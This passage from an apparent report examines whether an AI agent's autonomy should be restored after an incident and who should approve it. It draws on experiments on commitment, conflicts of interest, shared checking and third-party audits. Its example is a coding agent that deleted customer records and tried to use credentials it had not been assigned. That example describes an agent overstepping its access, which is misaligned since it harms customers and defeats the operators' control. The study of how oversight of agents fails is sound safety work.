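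A simpler argument for excluding responders is that they may be too cautious, although the usual worry is that they aren't cautious enough. Requiring two approvers blocks at least as many sound repairs as the stricter one would block alone. If fear of blame leads responders to refuse 40% of sound repairs, requiring both a responder and an outsider to approve blocks at least 40%, compared with 10% if the outsider decides alone. At 90 days per refusal, the expected cost is at least $1.44 million with both approvers and $360,000 with only the outsider.

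### Knowledge that stays with the responders

Excluding responders is a disadvantage when they know things the outsider doesn't. At the dental company, only the engineer on call had noticed the failed logins. Suppose that in half the cases where an outsider would approve a bad repair, a responder knows something that should prevent the approval. If nobody consults the responders, the outsider misses 30% of bad repairs and the expected loss is $600,000.

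Suppose instead that the responders give evidence, and the outsider grasps its importance 60% of the time. The miss rate falls to 21% and the loss to $420,000. If the responders can also veto the restoration, and do so in 80% of the cases where their evidence did not persuade the outsider, the miss rate falls to 16.2% and the loss to $324,000. If their signature is also required, and they withhold it whenever they know of a fault, the loss is $300,000. In this example, evidence alone saves $180,000 of the $300,000 that the responders' knowledge could save, and evidence with a veto saves $276,000.

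A five-day limit on the veto caps the loss at $250,000 each time frightened responders block a sound repair. If they wrongly veto 10% of sound repairs, the expected cost is at most $20,000, compared with the $96,000 that the veto saves. But if no one examines the objection within those five days, a bad repair will go through when the veto expires.

These figures assume that responders volunteer what they know. Aghion and Tirole show why responders might not, using a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows too little approves what her subordinate proposes, which gives him real authority. This happens more often when she is overloaded or in a hurry. Helping her learn more may therefore reduce his control. In the model, he shares information only if he expects to do better from her informed decision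 than from getting his way, so he withholds it if their interests differ enough.

An exclusion rule takes formal authority away from the responders at once, but they may keep real authority. A risk officer with six restarts to review and half an hour for each will probably approve whatever the responders recommend. The company then waits for an outside decision but still gets the responders' judgement, and only the risk officer signs the form.

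An outsider who knows little still has some power, because she can refuse approval until she sees evidence. Aghion and Tirole note this in a variant of their model where one option would harm the superior. If the superior can verify what her subordinate shows her, she can withhold approval until he rules that option out. For a restart, the outsider can verify test results and access logs, but not an engineer's assurance that the agent is fine. She must also be free to leave the agent off, which is hard when each day offline costs $50,000 and the head of product is waiting.

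### Numbers that only data can supply

Theory can identify which quantities matter, but not their values. The table starts from two approvers with a correlation of 0.5, a two-day delay and no wrongful refusals, then changes one number at a time until the second approver is no longer worthwhile.

| Quantity | Value in the example | The second approver stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repairs that are inadequate | 20% | Below about 10% |
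| Cost of a wrongful restart | $10 million | Below about $4.8 million |
| Correlation between the approvers' errors | 0.5 | Above about 0.76 |
| Each approver's miss rate when they share the task | 30% | Above about 37% |
| Delay | 2 days | Above 4.2 days |

Several of these limits are close to the starting values. A rise of seven percentage points in each approver's miss rate would cancel the benefit of the second approver, and few companies could detect such a rise. The limit on cost supports reserving the second approver for restarts that could do serious harm.

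A company can estimate the costs and the delay from its own records. Miss rates are harder to estimate, because a missed fault shows up only if it later causes trouble. Bunn recommended having people outside the guard force design security exercises with mock attackers to learn about shirking. But staff know when an exercise is happening and may shirk less during it. Drills with planted faults have the same weakness unless the company mixes them in with real repairs.

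Yang and Park give a formula for estimating the correlation from counts of errors. For two approvers, it subtracts the second approver's usual miss rate from the share of the first approver's misses that the second also missed, then divides the result by one minus the second's usual miss rate. They tried the formula on student operators in a nuclear simulator and got values from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each value rested on only one or two joint failures. Each student also performed both actions in a pair, so the results concern one person's repeated mistakes rather than mistakes shared by two people.

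A company would also struggle to estimate the correlation precisely from a small number of drills. Suppose it runs 40 drills with planted faults, and each approver misses 12, including 8 that both miss. The estimated correlation between their misses is 0.52, but even if the company knew the miss rate exactly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.86. At the low end, the second approver saves almost four times what the two-day delay costs. At the high end, the delay costs more than the approver saves.

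## Experiments on commitment, conflicts of interest and shared checking

Whether a second approver is worth the delay depends partly on how badly responders misjudge their own repairs and how much less carefully people check when they share a decision. Psychologists and economists have measured versions of both effects in the laboratory. People favour choices they made themselves, but only moderately, and some attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. A second person often adds little if they have the same stake in the outcome as the first or expect someone else to do the checking.

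### Staw's investment experiment

Most research on escalation of commitment builds on an experiment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. In it, 240 students at the University of Illinois made financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of its two divisions should receive extra money, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, which showed the chosen division either recovering or declining further. They then divided a new sum between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice gave the chosen division about half a standard deviation more than the other students did, and they gave it the most when it was declining.

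Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people online. The first decision concerned $10 million and the second $20 million. The table gives the average share of the $20 million that went to the division chosen first.

| Results of the chosen division | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
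|---|---|---|
| Improved | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Declined | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People who had made the first choice again gave it more money than people who hadn't, by 0.41 standard deviations. At that size, if one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who made the choice will have given it more about 61% of the time. But bad results made people invest less, whereas Staw's students had invested more. People also favored their own choice no more strongly after bad results than after good ones. Even those who had picked the failing division gave it less than half the money on average, though more than a newcomer would have.

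Other retests are less favourable. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran Staw's experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. The materials were in Polish, and Dhanda and colleagues suggest the translation may explain the difference. They also failed to reproduce a 2007 experiment in which personal responsibility and possible regret had increased commitment. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics, which normally include paying people according to their decisions. Their participants did react differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news meant a financial loss.

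*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of more than 35 years of research. It concluded that a strong threat to the decision-maker's ego was among the most powerful causes of escalation. The paper predates the failed replications, and any tendency of journals to publish positive results would also bias a meta-analysis. About 0.4 standard deviations is therefore a reasonable guess for the effect of attachment to one's own choice, and the true figure may well be smaller.

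### Who is committed to what

Staw's first decision corresponds most closely to launching an AI agent, the division's decline to the incident, and the second investment to restoring the agent. On this reading, the experiment's finding applies much more to the people who launched the agent than to the responders. At the dental company, it would apply more to the head of product, who wanted a coding agent that could run scripts unattended, than to the engineer on call, who only turned it off.

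Responders are committed to their diagnosis and their repair. When they ask to restore the agent's autonomy, they have usually seen no sign that either is wrong, so this is not yet escalation in the strict sense. The replication still applies to them, because people in it favoured their own choices after good results too. It suggests that responders will overrate their repair somewhat, but not that they will cling to it against clear evidence. Their situation is closer to escalation once a repair has failed. Staff at the Salem nuclear plant had cleaned and readjusted breakers that then stuck, and anyone who proposed more cleaning would have been in nearly the same position as Staw's students.

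Stopping the agent may also make the engineer too cautious about restoring it. None of these experiments tested people who stopped something and later decided whether to restart it, so the size of this opposite bias is unknown.

A company that bars its incident responders from approving the return of autonomy, but lets the head of product approve it, leaves the decision to someone with a stronger commitment than the responders have. If the concern is escalation of commitment, the exclusion should cover whoever decided to launch the agent or to give it the access it misused.

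Excluding everyone with a past decision to defend may not be enough. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that responsibility for a choice matters because people usually prefer what they have chosen. In their two experiments, newcomers who preferred the failing option reinvested about as much as the people who had chosen it, and responsibility had no further effect once the researchers controlled for preference. If they are right, a risk officer who has always been enthusiastic about coding agents could be as poor an approver as the manager who bought one.

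*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports a different result. Participants kept investing more often when they had made the first decision themselves than when a computer had made it, and their preferences did not explain the whole difference. This held even when they knew that the computer had picked the option with the best expected return. Their later decisions also had a lower expected value when they had made the first one. This matters because in most escalation experiments nobody can calculate the right amount to reinvest, so a responsible person who invests more than a newcomer might be right.

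The two papers disagree about the cause, but a company can act on both by asking a prospective approver whether they took part in the earlier decisions and whether they have already argued for or against the agent's return.

### Collecting evidence and weighing it

An approver depends on evidence that responders collect, so it matters whether the responders' judgement goes wrong when they look for information or when they evaluate it. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) studied the two steps separately in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*. In three of their four experiments at the University of Göttingen, participants could request further information after their investment had done badly. People who had made the investment searched in much the same way as people who had inherited it, and did not look mainly for good news about it.

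The bias appeared when people judged the information they had found. In the last two experiments, those responsible for the first decision rated information in favour of reinvesting more highly than information against it, which explained part of their extra investment. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people can easily notice that they have read only one side, but find it much harder to notice that they are being more critical of unwelcome information.

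If engineers behave in the same way, responders can be trusted to gather the logs but less so to interpret them. This favours a rule that excludes them from approving the restoration but lets them give evidence, as long as the approver sees the evidence before the responders' conclusions.

The Göttingen participants, however, chose from information prepared for them, so the experiments did not test how people decide where to look. Responders have to use their diagnosis to decide which of a hundred systems to examine. An engineer who blames a stray password may search fairly for evidence about passwords but never examine the agent's memory.

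### Replacing the person who decides

Researchers on escalation of commitment have long recommended that one person make the first decision and another make the next. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this advice in a working organisation and found "conditional support" for it.

Whether a new person sticks with a failing decision seems to depend partly on how close they feel to the person who made it. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) ran three experiments in which students took over a decision that had gone badly for somebody else. In the first, 55 students learned that a student called BG had put $5 million into a division that then did worse than its rival. They had another $10 million to divide between the two. Half had been told to imagine what BG thought and felt, and the others to stay objective.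 The first group gave the division BG had chosen 0.58 standard deviations more than the second group did.

In the second experiment, 54 students decided the pay rise and holiday of a disappointing employee. Beforehand, they had all written about a day in the hiring manager's life, some with the instruction to put themselves "in his shoes". Those given that instruction were more generous to the employee than the others, by 0.59 standard deviations. In the third, 33 economics students wrote about a time they had worked either with others or alone, then took over a failing investment from somebody they knew nothing about. Those who had written about teamwork invested 0.96 standard deviations more in it and felt worse about themselves when they saw its results.

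These effects look larger than the one in Dhanda and colleagues' replication, but the samples are tiny. In the first experiment, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than one standard deviation. None of the three experiments let the original decision-maker continue, so they cannot show whether a sympathetic newcomer is as biased as the person replaced. They do raise doubts about treating an approver from the next desk as an outsider, because two engineers who share an on-call rota and will need each other's signature next month have a much stronger connection than a student has with BG.

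This is a problem for the exclusion rule. The approver has to talk to the engineer on call to learn about the failed logins, and a long conversation with a colleague who has worked all night can make the approver sympathetic. The approver may limit this effect by asking her what she saw and not how she would feel about a refusal.

Newcomers may also become committed to their own decisions. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether changing the responsible person reduces escalation. It records the outcome as mixed, and the first of the paper's two experiments found no evidence of "temporal stability". This would be a particular concern for a company that restores an agent's autonomy in stages, because a risk officer who approved read-only access in the first week would have her own decision to defend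 by the third.

Bringing in a new decision-maker can also change how people behave beforehand. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which subordinates estimated a project's costs to obtain funding. When one superior approved the initial funding and another decided whether to continue, subordinates had less to gain from a reputation for accuracy. The results suggested that they understated the costs more at the start, which could cancel the benefit of having someone new decide later. Responders who expect a different approver after each incident might likewise present their repairs more favourably. A permanent approver would remember whose last assurance turned out to be wrong, which would give responders a reason to be careful.

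### Changing the terms of the decision

Companies too small to have an outsider need another way to reduce commitment. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several. The most effective included making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker and setting minimum targets in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed. Judging people on how they reached a decision also reduced escalation, but judging them on the result did not.

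The finding about how people are judged is the least certain. Later researchers repeated the experiment as closely as they could, then again with a stronger manipulation and more participants, and neither kind of accountability had any effect. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* suggests that accountability for the process works by encouraging a fairer search for information, which takes time. This might explain weak results, but it remains a hypothesis, and a company should not rely on telling responders that it will judge them on their method.

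*Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) also gives some support for minimum targets. The researchers presented projects as "real options", meaning that the first investment buys the right to continue or stop later. People who had made the initial assessment in this format saw later bad news as more negative and more important, and they escalated their commitment less. The researchers concluded that in such cases keeping the same decision-maker is better than bringing in a new one.

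This is the best experimental argument for leaving responders in the decision, provided that somebody has written down the stopping conditions first. The dental company could restore its agent for a week, on the written condition that the trial ends if the agent tries even once to use a password it wasn't assigned. The engineer who wrote that condition has then committed herself to ending the trial if that happens, as well as to the repair. Written conditions would also help an outside approver, and they take an hour of writing instead of two days of waiting. They don't cover dangers that nobody thought to list.

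Threats to reputation also depend on who is watching. *Pride before the fall* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2017) measured overconfidence with a general knowledge quiz and then gave people investment decisions. In the first study, 105 students in Amsterdam expected to explain their choices to a group, and the overconfident ones were keener to continue even when a €1,000 investment had an expected return of only €860. In the second, 121 students decided privately, and the overconfident ones escalated less. Two further studies, with 108 and 380 people, varied whether the decisions were public or private. Across all four studies, overconfidence was associated with escalation in public but not in private.

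An engineer who tells the managing director within an hour that a stray password caused the incident has publicly committed to a diagnosis. She would have had less to defend a week later if she had called it provisional or if a colleague had passed on the news. Either precaution requires no extra resources and can be used under any approval arrangement, including one in which responders decide alone.

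### Paid by one side

The business owner, who pays for every day the agent is off, has a conflict of interest even if somebody else launched it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, examined whether people with a conflict of interest know that they are distorting the truth. Participants judged the value of a company, some of them acting for an interested party such as a buyer or a seller. Those participants' public statements favoured their side, and so did the private judgements they gave when they had clear incentives to be objective. This suggests that they believed their biased figures, because if they had been exaggerating on purpose, their private figures should have been closer to the truth.

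Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, an overview of this research, likewise treats most of the problem as unintentional bias among well-meaning professionals. James Martin, summarising a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, adds that people cannot control such biases even when they try, and that very little ambiguity is enough to produce them. Evidence that an agent is safe to restore is usually far more ambiguous than a set of financial accounts.

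Two common remedies therefore look weak. Asking the head of product to be honest does not help much if she already believes what she says. A bonus for correct decisions may not help either, since incentives for objectivity did not remove the bias in the laboratory. Choosing an approver affiliated with neither side is more promising. Participants in these experiments had been on their side for less than an hour and had no career or friendships attached to it, so the effect could be larger for a manager who has been in the job for several years. Affiliation can also bias an approver towards caution, for example if the approver is a risk officer whose department exists to prevent incidents.

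Companies often let a conflicted person decide as long as they declare the conflict. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of such disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from another student who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, others when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to disclose this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Students who were told of the incentive discounted the advice, but by too little, and earned less than those who were not told.

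Advisers may have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate, or they may have raised their figures because they expected a discount. Either way, a form on which the head of product declares her interest and then recommends a restart could leave the approver worse informed. Disclosure is more useful when it leads to someone else making the decision. In experiments on second opinions, advisers with a conflict of interest gave less biased advice when they worried that a second adviser would reveal how poor it was. An approver who can call in an independent engineer may therefore get more honest answers from the first engineer, even if she seldom does so.

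### Two signatures and one shared interest

The four-eyes rule is based on the assumption that a second person makes misconduct harder. Researchers can test this with bribery games, in which either one person or two people decide whether to accept a bribe that harms others.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schickora reported that corruption became more common when a single official was replaced by a pair who had to decide together. Schickora's analysis of the pairs' messages found that arguments about profit dominated the discussions and crowded out concern for the people who would lose. Two officials who are uneasy about a bribe can give each other better excuses than either would have come up with alone.

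In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi studied corruption without a briber. One person privately rolled a die and reported the number. A partner saw the report, then did the same. If the two reports matched, both people received that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid best. Over 20 rounds, honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but pairs who gained equally reported matches in about 82% of rounds. People who reported both rolls themselves also cheated, but less. Cooperation apparently made lying easier to excuse, because each lie also benefited a partner.

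These games concern deliberate dishonesty, and most engineers who approve a bad repair have not lied to anyone, but the effect of a shared reward still applies. If the two people who sign for an agent's return both have a launch date that depends on it, their discussion will easily turn to reasons for going ahead. Moore and colleagues' result suggests that this can happen without either of them noticing. A second signature from the head of product would not add an independent check, because the head of product has the same interest in the launch.

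In Schickora's game both officials gained from the bribe, and in the condition where Weisel and Shalvi found the most dishonesty, both partners profited equally. The games therefore do not show that two approvers with different interests would behave badly, such as a responder paired with the head of customer support, who gains little from an early restart.

### Checking less when somebody else checks

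Research on diffusion of responsibility began with John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put students at New York University in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played a recording of someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and 31% among those who believed four others were.

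Adding one more listener therefore cut the share who acted in time by 23 percentage points. But the students could not see what the other listener was doing, and nobody had been assigned to help. Approvers sign their names and know what the company expects of them, which should make responsibility harder to pass on. The experiment shows that people can pass on responsibility when others are present, but the size of the effect on approvers has to come from studies of checking.

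In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues had individuals and two-person crews perform a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss the unreported problems and to follow the wrong instructions. Two people whose errors were independent would have missed far fewer problems, so something cancelled the benefit of a second person. Crew members may have relied on each other, or both may have trusted the same faulty aid. The error model treats these as different quantities, but the result does not distinguish between them.

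Training that warned participants about automation bias reduced how often they followed bad instructions from the automated aid, but not how often they missed what it left out. When approvers work from an automatically generated incident report, it may likewise be easier to teach them to question what the report contains than to look for what it omits.

In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people supervised an automated process either alone or knowing that a partner was supervising it too. Those with a partner checked it less often, and the pairs were no better than single supervisors at catching its failures. Reliance on the partner is the likelier explanation here, because the researcher measured how often people checked.

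A later experiment replaced the partner with a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, had 42 people look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the rest inspected boards that a robot had apparently already checked and marked. The robot was reliable for most of the experiment but missed five defects towards the end. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

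The miss rate rose from about 16% to about 34%. In the worked example of two approvers, a rise of seven percentage points was enough to cancel the benefit of the second approver. The comparison is rough, because each figure comes from about 20 people and five defects, and the participants were checking after a machine instead of alongside a person. It still shows that a loss as large as Sagan assumed for his guards is possible among people who are trying.

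The participants did seem to be trying. The images were blurred except where a participant moved the mouse, so the researchers could see where people looked. Both groups examined nearly the whole surface of the boards, took their time, and rated their own effort as high. The people who followed the robot had looked at the defects without noticing them. A company that checks whether its approver opened every log, and for how long, would not detect this kind of failure.

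The loss also appeared only after the robot had built up a good record. An approver who handles three restarts a year has little chance to get used to repairs being sound. The developer who approves two hundred of a returning agent's actions one at a time has many chances to get used to good results, as does a human approver who signs after an AI reviewer that is nearly always right.

Both kinds of approver would probably do better with separate tasks than with the same one. For example, the responder could certify that the repair works as designed, and the outsider could certify that the agent has shown no similar behaviour in the past three months. Neither could then assume that the other had covered their question. Only one person would examine each point, which loses some of the protection of a double check, but that protection may have been small to begin with.

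### From students to engineers

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, and most escalation studies asked them about imaginary money. Engineers know their systems, which should help them recognise a bad repair. But they also have reputations, bonuses and relationships with colleagues at stake, and these pressures seem to worsen the biases that come from commitment and affiliation. The laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate the effects in a real company.

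None of the experiments asked anyone to restore a contained AI agent. The circuit-board study is probably the closest, because its participants had to find what a capable robot had missed. But they had not helped build the robot, faced no deadline and had no authority to turn anything back on.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give working engineers a simulated company in which an agent has just caused damage, and an hour to contain and repair it. Some repairs would look complete but leave a planted fault, such as a note in the agent's memory. Researchers would randomly assign each decision about restoring autonomy to the responders alone, to the responders with a second person's signature, or to an outsider who hears the responders' evidence. They would count bad repairs approved, sound repairs refused and hours lost. In a further group, the outsider would receive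 the logs but not the responders' conclusions, to show how much of any benefit comes from the person and how much from the evidence.

The main obstacle is sample size. Researchers would need about 290 decisions on faulty repairs under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed faults from 30% to 20%. Few companies can spare that many engineers, though several could pool their incident drills. A smaller study could still detect a large effect, such as the doubling of missed defects among people who checked after the robot.

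## Field studies in banks, pollution audits and hospitals

Researchers have also studied how well bank managers, pollution auditors and nurses judge their own work and other people's when the consequences are real. The bank setting most closely resembles the experiments on commitment, because a manager who approved a loan may later have to decide whether to admit that it has gone bad.

### New managers and old loans

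A bank usually admits a bad loan in two steps. It first makes a provision, setting money aside for the loss it expects, and later writes off what it no longer hopes to recover. The provision reduces profit, and both steps embarrass whoever approved the loan, so that person has a reason to delay them.

Barry Staw, who ran the original student experiment on escalation, later tested whether a change of managers ends the delay in recognizing bad loans. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so it is unlikely that the old managers had simply lost their jobs over the bad loans.

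Newcomers may have recognised losses that their predecessors would not admit. But a new manager also benefits from writing off loans in her first year, even if some of them are sound, because people will blame her predecessor and her own later results will look better by comparison.

A later study, *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. It examines Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age, so poor results could not have caused the change. The new chiefs also raised provisions and cut lending, and share prices then fell. The researchers concluded that "ever-greening" by the old chiefs, or keeping bad loans alive with fresh credit, could not explain the results. At least some of the new chiefs' caution therefore seems to have come from something other than uncovering hidden losses.

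An outside approver might likewise refuse more restarts than the responders would without being any better at telling good repairs from bad ones. A company that judged the approver by the number of refusals would mistake this for rigour. To check the approver's judgement, the company could keep testing some of the refused agents in an isolated environment and see how many misbehaved.

Both bank studies are relevant to excluding the person who made the original decision, since the old manager had left and did not share in the later one. They are less relevant to excluding responders. The manager who approved a loan corresponds to whoever launched the agent or gave it its access, while the responders are more like the staff who try to recover the debt. The new bank managers also stayed to run the bank, so they would eventually suffer if they lent too little. Someone who approves a single restart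 and returns to another department does not have that reason to avoid excessive caution.

Changing the person may still work better than some gentler remedies. In their workplace study, Dunegan and colleagues found conditional support for changing the person but none for reducing the risk of project failure.

### Bad news before a handover

An expected change of staff can also improve the information that staff report. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a commercial bank that routinely moved its loan officers to new borrowers under a three-year rule. When officers expected to move, their reports on how likely their borrowers were to repay were more accurate and contained more bad news. The policy also made the bank's lending decisions more sensitive to the reports.

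According to the researchers, this happens because an officer who hides a borrower's trouble can expect the next officer to find and report it, so it is safer to report it first.

This supports rotating people and gives the responders a useful role. Officers who already knew the borrower, rather than the newcomers, wrote the better reports. At the dental company, the managing director could announce on the day of the incident that another engineer will take over the coding agent in two weeks and read its logs. The engineer on call would then have good reason to mention the failed logins she had thought unimportant.

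In the accounting experiment described earlier, reports seemed to become less honest when the superior who read them was due to change. In the bank, a new loan officer took over writing the reports and could inspect the same borrower. An approver who sees only what the responders give her is more like the new superior, while an engineer who takes over the agent and its logs is more like the new loan officer and is more likely to keep the responders honest.

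Rotation works less well when a successor cannot prove what she has found. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, distinguish hard information, which a superior can verify, from soft information, which a superior cannot. If the information about a loan is soft and the loan fails after passing to a new officer, the bank can't tell which officer is to blame, so officers have less reason to work hard on it. Using records of individual loans, the researchers showed that rotation can discipline staff but can also hurt performance.

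Responders have both hard information, such as an access log, and soft information, such as an engineer's impression that the agent has behaved oddly since its last update. If the agent returns and deletes more records, the engineer can blame the approval and the approver can blame the repair. Before a handover, the responders should therefore write down each change they made and a test that would show whether it worked. They should also record the engineer's impression, since somebody may be able to turn it into a test.

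Banks also lose knowledge when staff leave. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high turnover made banks worse at producing information, raised their risk and lowered their performance. The damage was greater when the bank lost experience and expertise. An exclusion rule need not do nearly as much harm, because the responders still work for the company and can answer questions. It does this kind of harm if the approver stops asking them, or if the company rotates people so often that nobody knows the agent well.

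### Grading an incident down to escape the rule

Few companies could find an outside approver for every minor fault, so most would apply an exclusion rule only to serious incidents. In the first few hours of an incident, a responder usually decides whether it is serious.

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending decisions in an organisation with a similar arrangement. The organisation tried to limit escalation of commitment by monitoring decision-makers more closely and by replacing them. Both measures worked to some extent, but some staff resisted giving borrowers a worse risk rating when the organisation was likely to intervene, and they increased their commitment to those borrowers. The researchers call this "intervention avoidance".

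Responders could avoid an exclusion rule in the same way. The engineer at the dental company might grade the deletion as moderate because a backup existed and the clinics were working again by the afternoon. She could do so in good faith, since a severity scale leaves room for judgement. But a moderate grade also lets her and her colleagues keep the right to restore the agent and skip two days of review. The head of product also wants the agent back and is unlikely to argue for a higher grade.

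To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose responders repair an agent after each of 100 incidents and 20 of the repairs are inadequate. As in the earlier model, responders miss 60% of inadequate repairs and an outsider misses 30%. The averages below depend on how many of the 20 inadequate repairs follow incidents that responders have graded down.

| Who judges the 20 bad repairs | Bad repairs approved |
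|---|---|
| Responders judge all 20 | 12 |
| Outsider judges all 20 | 6 |
| Responders judge 5 after grading down, outsider judges 15 | 7.5 |
| Responders judge 10 after grading down, outsider judges 10 | 9 |
| Same split, but responders miss 90% of their 10 | 12 |

The last row allows for the extra commitment that McNamara and colleagues observed. An engineer who has graded an incident as moderate may want to defend that grade as well as the repair, and so may look less hard for signs that the danger remains. In that row the exclusion rule prevents nothing, even though the company's records would show that an outsider had approved every serious restart.

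Nobody has measured how often responders to AI incidents do this. The decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the evaluation continue on 27 June 2026 shows how much can depend on the first person to assess an event, though there is no sign that the staff were avoiding a rule.

A company could limit the problem by defining a serious incident by facts that leave little room for judgement. For example, it could count any incident in which an agent used a credential that nobody had assigned to it or changed live customer records without permission. The engineer on call could apply that test in a minute, and someone else could check it later. The definition would include some harmless events, which is a reason to let an outsider, but not a responder, lower the severity grade.

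Banks also use independent reviewers. US supervisory guidance calls for formal policies for assigning risk ratings, a watch list of loans that need closer attention, and ongoing credit review by people independent of the lending, according to Community Banking Connections' *The Importance of Loan Risk Rating Systems*. A company that runs agents could have someone outside the response group regrade a random sample of its minor incidents every quarter. It could also keep the outside review short to give teams less reason to avoid it. A team will grade more incidents as moderate if a serious grade delays its work by two weeks than if it delays it by two days.

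### Who chooses and pays the outsider

A large field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat included random second checks. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. The auditors come from outside firms and have no part in running the plant, but the plant chooses and pays them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left about half under the old rules and, for the rest, changed four things:

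- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of doing the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the engineers' figures.

Audit reports under the old system were very inaccurate. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in chimney smoke, but when the engineers took measurements at the same plants, 59% did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated the true cost for a typical textile plant at about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

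| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit when engineers measured | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many plants as just under the limit. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that came from cleaner waste water at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report. A few very high readings at plants under the old system also enlarge the estimate. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and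 0.14 standard deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Similarly, a company may gain more from changing who appoints the approver than from searching for someone of unusual integrity.

The four changes were introduced together, so the results can't be attributed solely to auditors' independence from the plant. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have failed alone. If engineers repeated the measurements but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. If the regulator assigned auditors but nobody repeated their measurements, a plant could secretly pay its auditor. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when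 the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomise who received the bonus.

The experiment also didn't compare outsiders with the plant's own staff, so it is no direct evidence for excluding responders. It does suggest that using an outsider instead may help little if the people she judges can choose, pay or replace her. The dental company would repeat Gujarat's mistake if the head of product hired a consultant to approve the restart and could hire a different one next time. It would do better to have the managing director keep a list of approvers, draw one at random and pay for the review from a separate budget.

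The same concern applies to the embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, because the companies chose them. However, an assessor that publishes its findings also has a reputation to protect with outside readers.

The dirtiest plants became cleaner when they could expect more accurate reports, the opposite of the overcompensation that Sagan feared. This is encouraging for any form of outside approval, because responders who expect a demanding approver might repair an agent more thoroughly before asking to restore its autonomy. But the plants faced closure or the loss of their electricity, so a refusal would probably need to carry consequences for the response team to have a similar effect. If those consequences were too harsh, responders would again be tempted to give incidents lower severity grades.

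Pollution is also much easier to check than a repair to an AI agent. Two engineers can measure the same chimney ten days apart with the same method, and a large gap between their figures exposes a false report. No instrument measures whether an agent has stopped looking for passwords, so a second approver who disagrees with the first may simply have made a different judgement.

A company would also have far fewer decisions to check. With three restarts a year, re-examining one in five would mean one check about every 20 months, too few to tell a careful approver from a lucky one. The threat of a check might still make approvers more careful, but it would do less to prevent honest mistakes than to stop people inventing numbers, as many of Gujarat's auditors did.

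### Second nurses who already know the answer

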